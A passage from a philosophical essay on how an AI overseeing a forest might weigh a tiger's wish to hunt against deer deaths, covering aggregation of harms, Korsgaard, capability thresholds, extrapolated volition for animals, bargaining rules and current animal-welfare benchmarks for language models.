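With our original figures, D + 9F has to stay below 0.6. If F is 0.02, which is under two hours of full frustration for the tiger, the nine failed hunts add 0.18 and lower the break-even value of D to 0.42. If F is about 0.07, or six hours of frustration, the fear from failed hunts outweighs the tiger's residual harm even if D is zero.

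F may well be small. Some stalks presumably fail before any deer notices the tiger, and a deer that bolts may soon be grazing again. But one failed rush can frighten a whole herd. Stopping the hunt also wouldn't prevent all of this fear. A deer that smells a tiger doesn't know that the AI has made the tiger harmless, and if the AI steps in only at the last moment, the deer has already been frightened.

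### Four changes to the case

The tiger has a stronger case for hunting if the lure is not a workable substitute, but the value of D above which the AI should stop it rises only about threefold. At the published kill rate, that threshold is 0.54 if the lure works and 1.79 if it doesn't, so whether the lure works changes the decision only when D is between those values.

The tiger's case is also stronger if the deer dies quickly. The museum describes tigers forcing their canines into their prey's throat or spine, which may kill fairly fast. Other predators cause more suffering. In a passage that Bramble quotes, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard describes hyenas disembowelling living prey, and orcas chasing a mother whale until she is too exhausted to protect her calf. Even a painless kill would reverse the result only if the deer's lost years counted for very little.

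D can be negative if the alternative death is bad enough. Suppose a sick deer has no good life left to lose, and it would suffer 1 unit if the tiger killed it but 3 if it died slowly of disease. D is then −2, so the kill is better for the deer. The AI should allow the kill even if the tiger gets nothing from hunting, unless the AI can treat the deer or kill it painlessly.

The tiger's loss is far greater if the AI can't feed it, because a tiger with neither prey nor other meat would soon die. Fàbregas, Fosgate and Koehler, in *Hunting performance of captive-born South China tigers*, put twelve tigers one at a time into large enclosures in South Africa stocked with blesbok, a kind of antelope. In the enclosure with more cover, the best hunter killed a blesbok every 3.14 days. One male killed none there, and the researchers took him out after ten days because he was losing condition so fast.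 In the more open enclosure, seven of the tigers needed extra meat.

Even this doesn't clearly reverse the result. At 55.8 kills a year, each kill keeps the tiger alive for about six and a half days. If we value a day of life equally for tiger and prey and ignore the pain of their deaths, hunting is better only if each victim loses less time than that. Starvation is a terrible death, which counts somewhat in the tiger's favor, but the tiger starves only once, while hunting kills prey for years. An AI that adds up harms would usually have to let the tiger starve or, better, kill it painlessly. Anyone who finds that unacceptable probably objects to adding up harms at all.

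### Comparing claims one at a time

The AI could instead compare the tiger's claim with each deer's separately, and side with whichever animal would lose more. The number of deer then makes no difference. With our original figures, the tiger's claim for a year is 30 and each deer's claim is D. If D were 5, the deer's claims would add up to 250 and outweigh the tiger's, but the tiger's claim would outweigh any single deer's. The two methods disagree whenever D is between 0.6 and 30.

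But it's odd to measure the tiger's loss by the year. If the AI makes a new decision every evening, the tiger has only one evening's residual harm at stake, about 0.08, and the deer almost always wins. A tiger that loses every evening would then endure a lifetime of frustration that the AI never considered as a whole. It seems fairer to compare the rest of the tiger's life with the rest of the deer's. If the tiger has ten years left, its claim comes to 300, or three years of full frustration. The deer's claim is the life it would have had, plus whatever the attack adds to the pain of dying.

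A tiger that eats well, enjoys its lure and is sometimes restless surely has the weaker claim. A tiger in constant misery might have the stronger one, and the AI would then have to let it kill more than five hundred deer over those ten years. That is hard to accept, but adding up harms is equally unattractive, since enough brief frights among the deer could outweigh a lifetime of torment for the tiger. The quality of the lure matters far more under one-to-one comparison, because a good lure may decide which animal has the greater claim.

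If the AI can't feed the tiger, the comparison is between one life and another. The deer no longer have an advantage from being more numerous, and the two sides may weigh about the same.

### The worst off, and extreme suffering

Many people think a harm matters more if it falls on someone who is already badly off. If harms to the worse-off animal count double, the break-even value of D falls from 0.6 to 0.3 when the deer is worse off and rises to 1.2 when the tiger is.

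A fawn that dies at a few months old has had so little life that it seems worse off than a tiger that lives for years with a lure. We could reasonably say the opposite if the tiger were so miserable that it would have been better off dead, while the fawn's short life was mostly good. A stricter rule, modelled on Rawls's concern for the least advantaged, would ignore everybody except the worst off. Under that rule, the AI should protect the fawn unless frustration ruins the tiger's life. It should also give the tiger a better lure whenever this doesn't make the fawn worse off.

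Absolute priority to extreme suffering would instead require the AI to prevent agony before any lesser harm, however many animals suffer the lesser harm. The deer's lost years would then matter only if the amount of agony were equal either way. If the tiger's kills are agonising and its own frustration is mild, the AI must stop the hunting, even to save a single deer. But if the tiger kills quickly and the deer would otherwise die in agony from disease, the same rule favours the hunt. To apply this rule, the AI would have to learn how deer die in the forest, and it would have a strong reason to ease the deaths that tigers don't cause.

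If a frustrated tiger also suffers agony, there is extreme suffering on both sides. The rule doesn't specify whether to add up the agony or compare it one animal at a time, so it doesn't settle the earlier disagreement in this case.

### Thresholds that forbid trade-offs

Under Nussbaum's capability thresholds, the AI can't weigh 30 units of frustration against fifty deaths. H and r matter only because they affect whether the tiger stays above the threshold. If it does, the AI should protect the deer, and if it falls below, the AI faces a tragic conflict.

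Cripps points out that theories of justice usually assume people's needs are compatible enough for almost everyone to reach the threshold. Tragic conflicts are exceptions among humans, but wild ecosystems depend on the sacrifice of individual animals.

In discussing medical research, Cripps also suggests that we can insist on our own basic capabilities only if providing them wouldn't undermine somebody else's. Sick people are entitled to help in reaching a decent level of health, but they can't demand that doctors experiment on healthy people. If the same limit applies to animals, the tiger is entitled to the best lure the AI can make, but not to a deer.

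That would decide the conflict in the deer's favour while accepting that the tiger had lost something important. The comparison is strongest against an AI that supplies the tiger with live prey, since this is closer to what researchers do when they use healthy people and harm them directly. It is weaker against an AI that merely lets the tiger hunt, although an AI that manages the whole forest can't easily claim to be a bystander.

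### Korsgaard's objection to adding up

Christine Korsgaard, a philosopher who draws on Immanuel Kant, thinks that adding harms across animals is a mistake in principle. In *Fellow Creatures* (2018), she argues that goodness is "tethered", meaning that everything good must be good for someone. She therefore argues in *Précis of Fellow Creatures* (2022) that the goods of different creatures don't add up to a larger good, because the total isn't good for anyone.

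Korsgaard (2025), in *Selections from The Natural History of the Good*, gives an example in which Adam and Bella each have 6 units of happiness. Taking some of Adam's chocolate and giving it to Bella would leave him with 5 and her with 9. The total would rise from 12 to 14, but Bella would be better off and Adam worse off, and there is no person Adam-plus-Bella for whom things would have improved.

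If Korsgaard is right, N × D isn't the size of any harm, because each of the fifty deer loses only D. But one tiger lives through all its frustrated days. Korsgaard accepts that it makes sense to add up goods within one life, though she warns that the total may not measure how good the life is. Her view therefore removes the deer's advantage in numbers but still lets us count the tiger's long frustration.

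Sebo (2019), in *Review of Fellow Creatures*, doubts that tethering rules out totals. Each animal's pleasure could be good for that animal, and a total could be good because the pleasures in it are good. This is a fair objection to the claim that totals make no sense, but Korsgaard also has a moral reason for rejecting them. In Erich's *Interview with Christine M. Korsgaard*, she complains that utilitarians treat people and animals as "just the place where the valuable things happen". For her, a deer's pleasures matter because the deer matters, and it is disrespectful to the deer to suppose that another animal's gain could make up for what the deer loses.

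### What Korsgaard's view asks of the AI

Korsgaard still allows us to compare the strength of two individuals' claims. She says we should save one person's life rather than give chocolate to thousands, because the person in danger has a greater claim on us than any one person who would like a chocolate. An AI could reason the same way about the fed tiger. If a deer's life matters more to the deer than hunting real prey instead of a good lure matters to the tiger, the deer has the greater claim. The AI would owe protection to each deer separately, and would owe it just as much if there were only one.

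Yet the people who go without chocolate lose nothing they already had, and the tiger does. Korsgaard says that our moral reasons for helping some creatures don't allow us to do so at the expense of others. In a footnote she mentions a gamekeeper who teaches orphaned cheetahs to hunt by tying up a goat where they can reach it. She takes such cases to call into question whether we can achieve the good of all animals. The AI is in a better position than the gamekeeper, since its tiger can live without hunting. It is also not quite like someone who takes Adam's chocolate, because the deer never belonged to the tiger. The best reading of her view, I think, would let the AI protect the deer but require it to treat the tiger's loss as a real one. <br>

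Korsgaard herself opposes a general programme to end predation. It would require people to control how wild animals breed, and she compares it to gentrification, in which one community has to leave so that a more convenient one can move in. She argues that changing the nature of tigers does not help tigers, because it only replaces them with other animals. She calls these arguments tentative and incomplete. They count against redesigning predators or making them extinct, but much less against saving an individual deer.

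Philosophy Now's *Fellow Creatures by Christine Korsgaard* quotes her as saying that we must end predation "only if we take on the role of the creator", which we have no obligation to do. Sebo replies that people already affect which wild animals exist and how they live, so it may be too late to refuse the role. His reply applies even more to an AI that feeds the tigers and limits deer births. In her later work, Korsgaard says that a creator of sentient beings must make as good a world as possible for whoever comes to exist. An AI with this much control might therefore owe future deer a forest without hunting and future tigers a life in which they don't miss hunting.

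Sebo's other complaint is that Korsgaard offers no way to resolve conflicts between animals. Comparing claims resolves some conflicts, but not those between equal claims. For those, Korsgaard defends John Taurek, who argued in "Should the Numbers Count?" that if we can save either one person or five others, we might toss a coin to give everyone the same chance. This suits a single rescue, but a tiger has to eat repeatedly. Suppose the AI has no meat to feed the tiger and must choose between its life and the lives of the deer. If the AI tosses a coin for every deer, the tiger may lose about half its kills and could starve anyway. If it tosses once for the tiger's whole life, that toss may condemn several hundred deer.

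## What predators would want under extrapolated volition

Comparing harms requires judging how much the tiger and the deer each stand to lose. An AI that followed SCEV would base much of that judgment on models of what the animals would want if they knew more and reasoned better. If those extrapolated wants agreed, the conflict over hunting would be resolved. But the tiger's wish to hunt is part of the extrapolation base, and Yudkowsky's worry about animals with strange preferences is most pressing for predators.

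### Moret's answer to the fear of violent goals

Moret concedes that an AI that included wild animals' wishes might end up with violent goals of its own, since many of these animals have goals that favour predation and nobody knows in detail how extrapolation would work. But Moret replies that leaving animals out would be more dangerous, because the victims' wishes would then not count against a future full of suffering. Moret thinks the desire to be free of unbearable suffering is probably the strongest any sentient being can have. Because there would also be a vast number of victims, the predators' wishes could hardly outweigh theirs.

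This is a convincing reply to the fear of astronomical suffering, meaning suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. Moret does not say what the AI should do about a tiger that kills a deer once a week. Part of the reasoning applies here too, since a deer in a tiger's jaws presumably wants to escape as much as any victim on another planet would, and deer greatly outnumber tigers. But outnumbering tigers helps the deer only if the AI adds wishes together, and CEV in its original form acts only where wishes agree.

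Moret also describes the predators' preferences as "corrupted". If extrapolation would correct them, the predators would no longer want to hunt, so their victims' preferences wouldn't need to outweigh theirs. If it wouldn't, "corrupted" is Moret's own judgment of the tiger's wish to hunt, which the tiger wouldn't share even on reflection.

In a presentation on aligning AI with the values of other animals, Ziesche (2023) lists predation among the challenges of combining those values. Moret's argument shows that this challenge is no reason to prefer a human-only AI, but it doesn't resolve the challenge.

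### An informed tiger that still wants to hunt

Arbital's page on CEV describes three ways to extrapolate a person. We can imagine that the person knows more facts, has considered more arguments, or understands and controls themselves better. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred asked for the wrong box and needed only more facts to ask for the right one.

Animals can benefit from this simple kind of extrapolation. Suppose the tiger is about to eat a poisoned carcass. It presumably wouldn't want the meat if it knew what the meat would do to it, so an AI that takes the carcass away is acting on the tiger's behalf. Ziesche mentions the general problem that some of an animal's short-term preferences are bad for its long-term health, and we can solve it without imagining a tiger that can reason philosophically.

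Hunting is different because the tiger isn't making a mistake. It wants to catch a deer, and when it succeeds, it gets what it wanted. A tiger might hunt less often if it understood that the AI would always feed it and that a kick from a deer could break its jaw. But knowing exactly how much a deer suffers wouldn't by itself give the tiger a reason to stop. Plenty of human hunters know that deer suffer and hunt anyway, and a tiger might use the knowledge to hunt better.

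Arbital gives the example of someone who wants revenge on the Capulets, the family in *Romeo and Juliet*, but might give up this wish after a long talk about what revenge does to civilisations. The talk would work because the person already cares about civilisation. A tiger may care about its cubs, but we know of nothing it cares about that we could appeal to in an argument for caring about deer.

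An informed tiger would also know that the AI's lure is a machine, which the living tiger may never find out if the lure is good enough. If the tiger only wants something to stalk and catch, this knowledge makes no difference. But if it wants real prey, the informed tiger might reject a lure that the living tiger enjoys. It would be strange to let a deer die for a preference that no actual tiger has, so an AI should be wary of extrapolation even when it has all the facts right.

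### A tiger that comes to care about the deer

Moret expects extrapolated minds to be better informed and more cooperative, and therefore to hold better justified ethical views. In a reply to a reader online, Moret guessed that extrapolated animals would want something like Pearce's project of ending suffering throughout nature, unless they preferred to have the real animals' minds enhanced. If so, the extrapolated tiger might favor redesigning tigers, and the AI would not have to choose between the tiger's interests and the deer's.

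But cooperation doesn't follow from knowledge. According to Anima International's *What would an animal-aligned AI be aligned to?*, many highly intelligent people who believe deeply in fairness and compassion give animals almost no moral weight. If people can know what a deer feels and remain indifferent, we shouldn't expect knowledge alone to change a tiger. Someone would have to make the model of the tiger more cooperative on purpose. This is partly justified for humans, because most people would like to be kinder than they are, and CEV is meant to capture what they would want if they were. A tiger has no such ideal, so if its model turns out to be kind, that may only reflect what the model's makers wanted.

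Moret's expectation also weakens the case for SCEV. Moret says that arguing about what the extrapolated models would prefer amounts to arguing about which ethical views are most reasonable. If that is right, any mind that reflected well enough would reach much the same views, and it would hardly matter whether the AI started with humans or tigers. CEV would then protect the deer as well as SCEV does. Moret wants animals in the base because humans might still favour humans after reflecting, but in that case tigers might still favour tigers too.

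Moret could reply that including animals is insurance, since we don't know whether reflection makes minds impartial. That is sensible and may justify including the deer. But the same uncertainty applies to the tiger, so we can't assume it would give up hunting.

### A question without an answer

Under Yudkowsky's definition of CEV, the AI should extrapolate our wishes in the way we wish it to. In online discussions of CEV, some people have objected that a dog has no wishes about how anyone should extrapolate it, so the question of what a dog would want under CEV has no answer. A tiger has no such wishes either, since it has never wondered whether it would like to be cleverer or whether its hunger or its curiosity should take priority. Arbital acknowledges that even for people, better self-control raises the question of which parts of the self should control the others, though people can at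 least have opinions about that.

A defender of extrapolation might reply that a very simple animal is easy to extrapolate, because its goals hardly change and its considered wishes are therefore the same as its present ones. We can often work out those goals by watching the animal in the surroundings in which it evolved, but this method becomes unreliable when the surroundings change. For example, small fish that behave sensibly in a stream can get themselves killed when kept as pets. The tiger in our forest has a machine that brings it meat, which tigers did not evolve to deal with, so we may not be able to tell from its habits in the wild what it would choose now.

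Others doubt there is a sharp line between people and animals here. Nobody has shown that human wishes are orderly enough to extrapolate while a dolphin's are not. But if dolphins are included in the extrapolation base, it is hard to exclude dogs and then rats, and eventually the AI has to work out what a parasitic wasp would want if it understood what its young do to the caterpillar they eat alive. We could describe a wasp that understood this and was sorry, but almost everything in the description would come from us. Arbital also uses a parasitic wasp as its example of a mind whose extrapolated wishes might be utterly alien.

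Yudkowsky includes very young children, who have no wishes about extrapolation either, so the lack of such wishes can't be enough to exclude the tiger. But a child will probably grow up to have opinions about what kind of person to be, and we can use the views of adults as a guide. A tiger cub's normal development shows us what a healthy adult tiger wants, but not what a tiger would think about ethics.

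So the objection seems right about the more ambitious kind of extrapolation but not the simple kind. There is an answer to whether the tiger would want the poisoned carcass if it knew about the poison. But whether it would approve of hunting after a thousand years of moral philosophy may have no answer, because we could make it approve or disapprove by choosing how to turn it into a philosopher.

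### Whether the changed mind speaks for the tiger

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy objects that a long enough extrapolation under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) would replace us with somebody else. Moret replies that extrapolation changes only the models of individuals, but the AI then acts on the preferences in those models. If the AI predicts that an extrapolated tiger would lose interest in hunting and vote to end it, the living tiger still has the drive to hunt and has to bear the frustration.

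Moret also argues that a mind can improve enormously and still be the same individual, under conditions that come from Nick Bostrom and other writers. The changes should happen gradually and add new abilities without removing old ones. The individual should still use its old abilities sometimes, and keep its memories, its relationships and many of its basic desires. A model tiger that learned ethics but kept its love of the chase might meet these conditions. One that no longer wanted to hunt would have lost a basic desire, though it might have kept enough of the others.

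But even if the model is the same individual as the tiger, it may be a poor judge of how the tiger should live. Unlike Fred, who could see the diamond and agree that he wanted box B, the tiger can't review its model's reasoning and agree with it. The best available check is how the living tiger fares when the AI follows the model's advice. If the tiger eats well, returns eagerly to its lure and shows no sign of distress, the advice was probably good for it. If the tiger is miserable, the AI should not keep harming it because a cleverer version of the tiger approves.

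It would help to ask the model what it wants for the tiger as the tiger is now, rather than what it wants for itself. Even a model that had become kind might advise the AI to keep the chase in the tiger's life. But a commenter on Arbital's page, drawing on the philosophical literature on ideal advisers, warns that an adviser far superior to the being it advises might find that being's life so limited that it recommends death. The commenter suggests restricting the adviser to knowledge and skills that the being could have acquired with enough time. That restriction would leave a person's adviser room for a lot of moral thinking but a tiger's adviser almost none, so the tiger's adviser would probably still want to hunt.

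### Who decides whether there will be more tigers

SCEV counts only the beings that exist when the AI acts, and adds new ones as they appear. Moret prefers this to counting everyone who would exist after the AI had acted. Under the alternative, an AI could create huge numbers of digital minds with very easily satisfied wishes, and then ignore everyone else.

Suppose the AI has to decide whether the next generation of tigers will hunt. Moret says that the extrapolated minds would know that any beings they brought into existence would join the base and influence what the AI did next. Moret counts this as a safeguard, because the minds would then avoid flooding the world with worthless digital minds. But it also gives the deer a reason to prevent the birth of more hunting tigers, since each one would add another wish to hunt. If the deer succeeded, the next base would contain no hunting tigers,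 and perhaps none of its members would want hunting to return.

Tigers have the opposite incentive. They might ask for more tigers, or for deer that don't mind being eaten. Either side could use its influence now to gain more later, and the deer would have the advantage if influence depended on numbers. An AI that filled the forest with easily satisfied plant-eaters on its own initiative would be doing what Moret's rule is meant to prevent, but the rule allows this if the present animals ask for it.

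Perhaps that isn't unfair, since somebody has to decide which animals will live in the forest. The rule also protects any deer born later, whose wish not to suffer counts from birth. But a decision to end hunting would come from the animals that happened to be alive when the AI began, not from tigers and deer in general. If the forest had held many tigers and few deer at that point, the decision might have been different.

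We also don't know whether the living tigers would object. A tiger presumably can't think about how many tigers there will be in a century. An extrapolated tiger could understand the question, but it might care only about its own cubs, or not care at all. Extrapolated deer might also have little interest in the distant future. If both were indifferent to later generations, human wishes could decide the matter even under SCEV.

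### Adding up wishes, requiring agreement and bargaining

Suppose the extrapolated tiger still wants to hunt real deer but would put up with a lure, while the extrapolated deer all want to live in safety. The AI then needs a rule for combining their wishes.

The AI could add up the animals' interests according to their strength. In a forest with one tiger and 99 deer, the tiger would have to want the hunt more than 99 times as strongly as the average deer wants to be safe from it. The deer would almost certainly win, and Moret's reply to the fear of violent goals assumes roughly this rule. But most animals are tiny, so the same rule could let them outweigh bigger animals of every kind. There are about 20 quadrillion ants. If each had a millionth of a human's influence, together they would have as much as 20 billion people. Moret would multiply the strength of a being's interests by the probability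 that it is sentient, but this may not reduce the ants' influence enough. He hopes that reflection would make the ants' models less likely to take over, but said that objections like this one had lowered his confidence in putting SCEV into practice.

The AI could instead act only where the animals agree, as CEV does with people. That rule works well for minor disagreements but badly for hunting, because the deer dies if the AI does nothing. Although the rule seems neutral, it would in effect let the tiger veto any protection for the deer.

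Still, tigers and deer might agree on a lot. Neither wants to starve or fall ill, and the tiger has no reason to refuse free meat and a lively lure. If the lure were so good that even the informed tiger didn't mind losing the deer, they could agree to end hunting. Moret seems to expect something like this, since under SCEV the AI would look for the outcome that satisfies as many wishes as possible, and it isn't clear that there is any conflict a superintelligent AI couldn't resolve.

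For cases where full agreement is impossible, Arbital gives the example of two people who want different juices when you can bring only one. It advises looking for a juice they both like. If there isn't one, it advises finding a juice that one of them likes and the other doesn't much care about, and tossing a coin or something similar to decide who wins. The tiger and the deer don't need a coin toss, because only the lure is tolerable to both. The deer want it and the tiger can live with it, but the hunt the tiger wants terrifies the deer.

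A third method is bargaining. In Bostrom's parliamentary model, which Arbital discusses, each party has limited influence and can use more of it on the decisions it cares about most. The deer would presumably use nearly all of theirs to avoid being eaten. The tiger could give up hunting in return for a larger range, a better lure or undisturbed dens for its cubs. This is an advantage over simple addition, which would let the deer win without giving the tiger anything.

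A tiger's bargaining power depends on what happens if the parties fail to agree. In Bostrom's original version, each party would then have an equal chance of becoming dictator. Thomas Cederborg noticed that this gives dangerous power to anyone whose wishes are terrible for everybody else. Suppose that a deer dictator would give each deer a benefit of 1, while a tiger dictator would do each deer a harm of 100. With 99 deer and one tiger, each deer's expected benefit is 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01. The deer would do better to accept a deal that gave them nothing, so a single tiger could claim all the benefits for itself. Yudkowsky agreed in 2023 that this is a sufficient reason not to use a random dictator as the fallback.

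A real tiger is less dangerous than that, because it wants only about fifty deer a year and doesn't want to make the others suffer. But other starting points also favour one side. If the tiger goes on hunting when talks fail, the deer have to offer it something in exchange for their safety. If nobody may harm anybody when talks fail, the tiger can't offer to stop hunting in exchange for anything, and has to rely on the kindness of the others for its lure. To choose between these starting points, the designers must already have decided whether the tiger has a claim to hunt, so bargaining can't settle that question.

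### A filter that removes the tiger

Yudkowsky also considers what to do if most people were selfish even on reflection, and would happily create artificial people and hurt them. Arbital suggests letting the people who contributed to the project reject such a result. The AI would then repeat the extrapolation without any mind, or part of a mind, that would ignore the welfare of others if it had unchecked power. Those left out would have little reason to complain, because they would have treated everyone else the same way.

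A tiger that still wanted to hunt after extrapolation would probably fail this test. So would the deer, unless reflection had taught it to care about others, because a deer with unchecked power might get rid of all the tigers without caring what happened to them. The filter would therefore remove any animal that extrapolation had failed to make moral, and the base might contain only humans again. The justification for excluding selfish people, that they would be demanding a fairness they refuse to others, also doesn't suit animals. A tiger doesn't demand fairness, and its indifference to deer is no reason to ignore its pain.

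### If humans alone are in the base

Arbital gives a more practical reason for leaving animals out from the start. Animals aren't paying for the project, and they won't withdraw support or start a fight if the project ignores them. All living people make a simple group that everyone who might fight over the AI can agree on. Moret replies that extrapolating one person would be simpler still, and nobody thinks that would make it fairer. Yudkowsky also includes children and people who have never heard of AI, who have no more power over the project than a deer has. He includes them partly because leaving them out would seem unkind, and Moret thinks leaving animals out is unkind too.

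Leaving animals out of CEV wouldn't remove the conflict between tiger and deer, because humans would have wishes about it. Arbital says people who care about animals wouldn't need to seize control of CEV. Most of humanity would get little out of hurting animals once a superintelligent AI could provide for everyone, so even a small group that strongly objected should be able to prevent it. That is plausible for factory farming, since people could eat something else, but less plausible for predation, because many people love wild tigers and would hate to see them turned into animals that chase machines.

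If humans still had strong and opposite wishes about hunting after reflection, an AI that acted only on agreement would not interfere with it. Tigers would go on killing deer because humans disagreed, and the AI would not have considered how much either animal had to lose. People might instead agree to provide robot prey, especially if it looked real enough that hunts were still a spectacle. That would suit the deer, but the AI might design the robots to please human spectators rather than the tiger.

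Extrapolated humans might reach a better decision than this suggests. They would know what a kill is like for the deer and how frustrated the tiger would be without one, and they might care about both. Neither animal could understand the conflict and take an interest in both sides unless we invented much of its psychology, so this is a real advantage of CEV. But humans might care more about the forest they like to imagine than about the animals that live in it.

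### What current tests of AI ask about animals

Researchers already test how language models reason about animals. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (Brazilek and Tidmarsh, 2026) describes the best documented of these tests, ANIMA (Animal Norms In Moral Assessment), which began with 26 questions and now has 115. Another language model judges each answer on up to 13 dimensions, such as whether it considers animals' interests, offers less harmful alternatives and admits uncertainty. Some questions cover wildlife management, but none of the dimensions is specifically about harm that wild animals do to one another.

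A model that did well on ANIMA might still tend to side with the deer. One dimension rewards answers that prioritise severe harm over minor harm, and harm to many animals over harm to few. Another rewards answers that suggest cheap alternatives that reduce harm, which would favour the lure. Developers who trained a model to score highly could therefore give it a view about predators without discussing the subject.

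The other tests focus on what people and AI systems do to animals. *AnimalHarmBench 2.0* includes a choice between saving a farmed pig and saving a wild boar, neither of which threatens the other. *HarvestBench* (2026) measures whether AI agents will give something up to avoid killing animals. *Your AI Travel Agent Would Book You a Bullfight* (2026) tests whether a model's concern for animals affects what it does when it can use tools, because earlier tests had examined only what models wrote.

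Developers also use written principles to train models. Anima International quotes an example from Anthropic's guidance for Claude, calibrated uncertainty, which means that Claude should be no more confident than the evidence warrants. That would be a good principle for a model asked about the tiger, but the model couldn't use it to decide whose side to take once the evidence is in.

Anima International proposes training AI on many cases where people who care about animals already agree. For example, a purchasing agent should pay somewhat more for eggs from better-treated hens. It concludes that nobody knows whether an AI that had learned from such cases would make decisions we could endorse about harder ones, including whether to end predation using gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population.

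Limited evidence suggests that concern for one kind of being can spread to another. Brazilek and Tidmarsh trained a small language model on about 3,000 invented documents that portrayed compassion for animals favourably. Its ANIMA score rose to 77 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for a model trained on questions and answers. In a related experiment, documents about animals also made a model more compassionate towards humans, whom the documents never mentioned. But the lead on ANIMA disappeared after further training on 5,000 ordinary examples, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to settle an AI's values early.

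Even if the effects of the training had lasted, it would have taught the model to identify more victims. But the tiger and the deer are both potential victims of the AI's decision, so the model also needs a way to decide what to do when it can't satisfy both. The cases Anima International recommends can't teach this, because in nearly all of them the animals' interests conflict only with human money or convenience. In a better training case, an owner would ask whether to let a well-fed cat out while a bird is on the lawn.
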